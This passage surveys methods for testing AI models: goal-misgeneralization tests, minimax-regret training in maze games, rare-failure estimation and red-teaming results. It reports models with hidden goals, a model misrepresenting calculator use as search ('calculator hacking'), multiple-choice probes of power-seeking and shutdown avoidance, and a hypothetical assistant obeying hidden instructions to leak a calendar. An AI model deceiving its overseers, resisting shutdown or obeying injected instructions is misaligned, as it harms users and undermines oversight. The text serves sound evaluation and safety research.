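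| What does a pass mean? | The model didn't follow the listed proxies in those situations | Attackers of the stated kind failed at the stated effort |

When testing which goal a model has learned, a tester can write the situations that distinguish the possible goals before the model exists. The same CoinRun levels, for example, can test many agents fairly. A fixed set of attacks is much less useful because it can become outdated, as ANLI did.

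Even recent attacks tend to make a more robust model look safer than it is if they were collected from less robust models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people tried to hijack 13 leading models. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on the less robust ones, but the reverse was not true.

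A goal test measures how often the model follows a proxy in a given kind of situation, so a rate of 2% may mean trouble in 2% of such cases. In a manipulation test, an attacker who finds the 2% can return to it every time, so the average can understate the risk. Averaging over the attacker's aims can also hide differences in how harmful they are. In CAISI's earlier tests, the average attack success rate over five malicious tasks was 57%, rising to 80% with 25 attempts at each. Those tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program, so the average is a poor measure of how much damage an attacker could do.

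A minor model update can make a manipulation result out of date. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), attacks succeeded 2.72% of the time against Fable 5 and 8.19% against Fable 5.1, compared with 5.76% against Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5's rate was lower than Fable 5.1's partly because it declined more often. It answered 56.1% of a matched set of adversarial prompts, while Fable 5.1 answered 76.4%. The tester should therefore also check for needless refusals.

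For deciding whether to release a model, a test that estimates how much effort it takes to break the model is more useful than one the model passes only if nobody ever succeeds. The second kind of test would often give the same result for every model. In CAISI's contest, participants made more than 250,000 attempts and broke all 13 models at least once, though some much more often than others. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes how a developer could estimate how far the effort required would deter people from misusing the model, and from this calculate the remaining risk. The developer would keep measuring after release, for example by paying people to report new jailbreaks, and would strengthen the safeguards or change how it offers the model if the estimated risk became unacceptable.

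## Can a search for worst cases also reveal a wrongly learned goal?

A search for worst cases can reveal a wrongly learned goal if it covers situations that could arise in practice and the tester then checks which goal the model was pursuing when it failed. A search over arbitrary inputs also finds many failures, but most are poor evidence about goals.

### Why search at all?

Suppose a mouse in a maze game has learned to go to the top left corner, because the cheese was nearly always there in training. If the cheese is somewhere else in one maze out of 10,000, a tester who tries 1,000 random mazes has about a 10% chance of seeing one such maze. A program that searches for mazes where the mouse does badly might find one much sooner. The tester also wouldn't have to think of "go to the corner" as a possible proxy goal beforehand.

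Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, built a training method on this idea. Each maze is a level $\theta$, and $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the average reward that a policy $\pi$ collects in it. The policy's regret is the gap between the best possible reward in that level and its own:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

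With a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese (and ignoring a small discount for slowness), the corner-seeking mouse has these regrets:

| Maze | Best possible reward | Mouse's reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheese somewhere else | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cheese behind walls, out of reach | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Searching only for the lowest reward can't distinguish the last two rows. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried it, the search collected mazes in which the agent never scored. With most training mixes, around 80% of these mazes were impossible to solve, and the agents didn't become competent at any kind of maze.

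Minimax regret training sets the agent against an adversary, a program that chooses the levels:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\Lambda}\ G(\pi;\Lambda)$$

Here $\Lambda$ is a mix of levels and $G(\pi;\Lambda)$ is the average regret over it. In practice, the adversary estimates the agent's regret on new levels, stores the levels with the highest estimated regret, and trains the agent on them. While the mouse ignores the cheese, mazes with the cheese out of place have high regret, so they stay in the store and the mouse often trains on them. Once the mouse learns to follow the cheese, their regret falls and other levels replace them.

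### The guarantee and its assumptions

Two theorems compare this with ordinary training, which maximises average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1, and that a share $\alpha$ of training levels and a share $\beta$ of deployment levels are distinguishing, meaning that the intended goal and the proxy require different actions. A policy that follows the proxy can lose more than $C$ in each distinguishing level, and training may stop anywhere within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible result.

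If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, ordinary training can end with a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly and falls short by more than $\beta C$ in deployment. For example, let $\alpha$ be 0.01, $\varepsilon$ 0.02, $\beta$ 1 and $C$ 0.5. The policy loses at most 0.01 in training, which is close enough to perfect for training to stop, but it loses more than 0.5 in deployment. (Like the theorem of Friedl and colleagues, this shows that the wrong goal is possible, not how often it occurs.)

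Any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best average reward in deployment, whatever the mix of levels. An agent that can see which level it is in could act perfectly in every one, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on the adversary's worst mix, and therefore on every other mix. The corner-seeking policy in the example fails this condition, because the adversary can push its regret above 0.5 by choosing only distinguishing levels.

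The guarantee depends on demanding assumptions. The adversary must be able to reach the distinguishing levels, and the agent must be able to train in them. The guarantee weakens if the adversary finds levels that are only close to the worst, or if the agent can't see everything relevant about its level. The reward also has to be right in the distinguishing levels, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that reward functions may well be wrong in such corner cases. For a language model, this may be the hardest condition to meet, as with the code faults an engineer can't see.

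### Results in three maze games

The experiments used three games with known proxies. In one, the cheese was usually in the corner, and in another it was usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse earned reward for opening chests with keys. Keys were scarce in most training levels, so collecting every key was usually sensible. The share of distinguishing levels in the training mix ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with 0% and 100% for comparison.

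Agents given ordinary training on the fixed mix learned the wrong goal unless at least about 10% of the levels were distinguishing in the corner and chest games, or about 1% in the dish game. The 10% figure is higher than one might expect from CoinRun, where 2% made a large difference. The agents that failed did well on ordinary levels and had high proxy scores on the distinguishing ones, so they were still competent.

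The adversaries did better. In the corner game, all of them taught the right goal when 1% of the levels were distinguishing. The most advanced one could edit its stored levels to make similar ones, and it used an exact calculation of the best possible reward in each level. It taught the right goal in all three games at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, down to 1 in 100,000.

Longer training on the fixed mix of levels was a poor substitute for training with an adversary. In the dish game with 0.1% distinguishing levels, agents trained on the fixed mix gradually recovered after 200 million steps. When distinguishing levels were rarer, these agents still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than agents trained with most of the adversaries did after 200 million.

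The proxy's visibility also mattered. The dish took up six channels of the agent's input and the cheese only one. When each had one channel, all the methods performed fairly well, even with few distinguishing levels.

The failures are at least as informative:

- An adversary that could only choose among levels from the training mix had nothing to find when the mix contained no distinguishing ones. When its edits could move the cheese, it taught the right goal even then.
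- The weaker adversaries failed when distinguishing levels were very rare.
- In the chest game, one adversary did worse than ordinary training. It estimated the best possible reward in a level from the highest reward that the agent had ever collected there. The distinguishing levels had ten keys and only three chests, so the agent seldom did well in them by luck. The estimates were too low, and the levels that mattered most seemed to have little regret.
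- Some agents had blind spots. When the researchers moved the cheese through 122 positions in a single maze, these agents missed it in particular places.

These experiments used the search for training, but a tester could run the same adversary against a trained agent. An agent that can't find its way also has high regret, so to identify a wrongly learned goal, the tester would still need to measure how well the agent achieves the proxy goal in the levels the search found.

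There is some evidence that a search can also uncover a goal in a language model. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI investigator that examines a model trained to have a hidden goal, using conversation, data analysis and tools for looking inside the model. A single investigator found the goal 13% of the time, and often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Combining the findings of many investigators raised the success rate to 42%. Because researchers trained the goal in deliberately, we can't tell whether a goal that arose by accident would be easier or harder to find.

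### What a failure means depends on where one searched

A search with no limits on its inputs will nearly always find some mistake. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any picture, however different from an ordinary photograph, and classifiers had to avoid confident mistakes. *Defuse* (2021) notes that people can find many such mistakes even in classifiers that perform very well.

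Searches over text can be just as productive. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained language models to write readable prompts that make another model behave in a chosen way. The prompts succeeded on every harmful request in one test set and produced false statements 85% of the time in another experiment.

If a search can bring out nearly any behaviour its user picks, finding a behaviour shows only that some prompt causes it. For instance, a long prompt might get a model to play a villain who seeks power, but that isn't much evidence that the model seeks power without such a prompt.

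| Space searched | Example of a failure | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes to pixels | A gull becomes "sparrow" after changes that nobody can see | An attacker who controls the pixels can cause an error |
| Any prompt | The model threatens its user after a long and peculiar prompt | Anyone who finds that prompt can cause the threat |
| Situations that could arise | The mouse runs past the cheese to reach the corner | The model may do this with no attacker present, possibly because of a wrong goal |

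Researchers have restricted searches to realistic situations since at least 2018. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), the adversary draws a batch of starting conditions from the ordinary distribution, picks the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and runs the agent from there. It repeats this until the agent fails catastrophically. OODSelect similarly searches only existing natural examples.

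*Where World Models Break* (2026) applies a restricted search to world models, which are programs that predict what happens next in an environment. In one case, moving the start to another valid position raised the average error in a predicted position from 13.2 to 89.0 pixels. The failures had to recur under fresh random conditions, which rules out a single unlucky run. However, the search doesn't estimate how common such failures would be in use.

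A tester who restricts the search space may leave out the situation that matters. For example, if the adversary can't move the cheese, the search will never reveal that the mouse ignores it.

### Estimating how often a rare failure would occur

Once a search has found a failure, the tester needs to know how likely it is to come up. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this for outputs too rare to catch by random sampling. One of their two approaches is importance sampling, which draws inputs from a new distribution $q$ where the failure is more common, then corrects for the difference from the ordinary distribution $p$:

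$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[\text{failure}] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{failure}]\right]$$

The last factor is 1 if the model fails on $x$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose there are a million equally likely prompts and the model fails on ten of them, so the true rate is 1 in 100,000. A search identifies 100 suspicious prompts that include all ten, and the tester draws from those 100 half the time. Each suspicious prompt now has probability 0.005 instead of 0.000001, so each failure counts for 0.0002. About 5% of the draws fail, and 5% times 0.0002 is 0.00001, the true rate.

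If the search had missed five of the ten, the estimate would usually be about half the true rate, so the accuracy of importance sampling depends on how good the search is.

Their other approach needs no examples of the failure. It records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to them and extrapolates to the rare output. In one version, the tester splits each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. About 65,000 samples can give over 4 billion artificial ones, although the result is biased if the parts aren't independent.

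Wu and Hilton tested the methods on three small models, using outputs with true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They found these probabilities by brute force, using about 4.3 billion samples. Both methods beat random sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. But this setup is far simpler than an agent carrying out a harmful plan. The models had at most four layers, each prompt was a string of independently chosen tokens (words or parts of words), and each "failure" was a single token.

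Extrapolation should still be better in some cases. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output. A search would therefore put the probability of that output at zero, but the probability is easy to calculate by treating the output as random. Wu and Hilton hope similar methods could catch a model that misbehaves only outside tests. The tester would choose a distribution wide enough to give every possible real input some small probability, then estimate the chance of a catastrophic action under that distribution.

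Parulekar and Liu (2026) confirm that zeros are a problem in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They report that searching over inputs often finds no trigger for the rarest outputs. Their method instead works on activations and approaches the rare event in stages. For example, if 10% of the samples pass at each of eight increasingly strict thresholds, the estimated probability is $0.1^8$, or 1 in 100 million.

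The best estimator depends on how much overestimates and underestimates each matter. Parulekar and Liu's method generally did better when the two counted about equally. The method that combines parts of activations tended to overestimate, so it could do better when underestimates counted much more. A tester worried about catastrophes might prefer that bias.

Researchers can now estimate how often larger models give severe responses. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) does this for ten open models under a stated distribution of prompts, and applies the same method to commercial models that outsiders can only query. Its estimates agreed closely with random sampling wherever both were feasible. Nobody has checked its estimates of much smaller probabilities, where the method is most needed.

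### Forecasting failures that a test didn't find

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from tests in which nothing went wrong. A model's answers vary from one run to the next, so a prompt that seems harmless may still have a small chance of producing a bad answer. They call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability, $p$, and forecast its highest value across a much larger set of prompts.

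To do this, they convert each probability to a score:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that the highest scores should rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Suppose that the worst prompt in 100 typically has an elicitation probability of 0.01%, and the worst in 1,000 has 0.1%. The value of $-\ln p$ has then fallen by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91, and on a straight line it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase:

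| Number of prompts | $-\ln p$ for the worst prompt | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 2.1% |

They tried this on prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Over all their settings, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or roughly a factor of 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for theirs.

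A second experiment is closer to the question of goals. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a developer uses to give a model its role, for ordinary jobs in fields such as sales and medicine. None was written to attack the model. They then asked the model multiple-choice questions in which one option was a misaligned action, such as gaining power or avoiding a shutdown. When no system prompt in the test had made the misaligned option the more likely answer, the forecasts of its highest probability were off by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for the simpler method. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that answers to short artificial questions may not match what a model does in practice.

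The forecasts also assume that the later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, so they don't cover prompts that differ because the world has changed or an attacker has adapted.

Developers can reduce the first problem by using real conversations. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a new model answers recent user messages in place of the old one, and the company counts the failures. Across 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, the typical estimate differed from the rate after release by a factor of 1.5, and the worst by a factor of about ten. The models also seemed unable to recognise the exercise as a test. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the replayed conversations and 5.4% of the real ones as tests.

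OpenAI says the method would have caught "calculator hacking" before release, in which a model habitually used the web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. This behavior needed no attacker, and it looks like the model was rewarded for appearing to search.

Replaying conversations can't reveal very rare failures, and OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure any rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. The full paper, *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, adds that someone must recognise the misbehaviour when it appears.

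A sensible tester would therefore use a search to find failures and rank them by how often they are estimated to occur, but the ranking is only valid when nobody is choosing inputs to cause failures. Suppose a search finds two faults in a calendar program that handles 100 million requests a day. One needs a string of 40 particular symbols, which would practically never occur by chance. The other occurs when two meetings have the same name and guests, which happens in one request per million, or 100 times a day. The first fault is harmless without an attacker, but it may be much worse than the second if an attacker knows the string.

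### The four combinations of results

In training, the scheduling assistant from earlier always booked restaurants for its user. The goal test gives it a user who no longer wants to meet in person, while the manipulation test sends it invitations with hidden instructions to send out the user's calendar.

| Goal test | Manipulation test | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Arranges a video call and ignores the hidden instructions |
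| Pass | Fail | Arranges a video call, but sends the calendar to a stranger |
| Fail | Pass | Ignores the hidden instructions, but books a restaurant |
| Fail | Fail | Books a restaurant and sends the calendar to a stranger |

An assistant that passes both tests is ready for the kinds of situations in the goal test, as long as any attackers are no stronger than those in the manipulation test.

If the assistant passes only the goal test, the developer could release it for use with trusted input, such as the user's own messages, and keep it away from strangers' invitations until the defences improve. The failure doesn't show that the assistant's goal was to leak the calendar, just as losing to its adversary didn't show that KataGo's goal was no longer to win.

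An assistant that passes only the manipulation test is easy to mistake for a secure one. Filters and limits on attackers won't prevent its failure, because users' ordinary requests are enough to cause it. The developer should restrict the assistant to situations where users want restaurants, or retrain it and test it again on new kinds of situations.

When the assistant fails both tests, the failures sometimes have a single cause. For example, someone who knows that the assistant favours restaurants could plant an instruction in a restaurant's booking page. To check for a shared cause, the developer can correct the goal and run the same attacks again. If the attacks work as well as before, the faults are separate and each needs its own repair. Neither result supports releasing the assistant.

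### No study compares the two across many models

A literature search found no study that gives many models both a goal test and a manipulation test and reports how the results correlate. The closest is Wang and colleagues' *Safety, or Just Capability?*, which scored about 40 models on avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios and on resisting jailbreaks. It mainly compares these scores with other measures, such as capability. Among 21 models, the more capable ones tended to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks (a correlation of −0.44), while capability had almost no relation to jailbreak resistance. This suggests that the two scores aren't interchangeable, although a blackmail scenario isn't a clean test of which goal a model has learned.

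Other comparisons support this only indirectly. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* found that three separate factors were needed to describe 134 models' results on eight safety benchmarks, and that a single factor accounted for only 47% of the variation. Those benchmarks covered refusals, harmful answers and truthfulness, so the study can't show how a model's goals relate to these factors.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) tested whether seven existing benchmarks could predict which models would become misaligned during reinforcement learning, and most could not. A test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user thinks, predicted misalignment strongly in one environment (−0.87) and moderately in a second (−0.57), but not in a third.

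Applying the image-classifier results to learned goals is still an analogy. The image studies compared two scores for the same task, giving the right label, in hundreds of models. A goal test is used to determine which of two tasks a competent model is carrying out, and nobody has measured whether resistance to attacks predicts which one it is.
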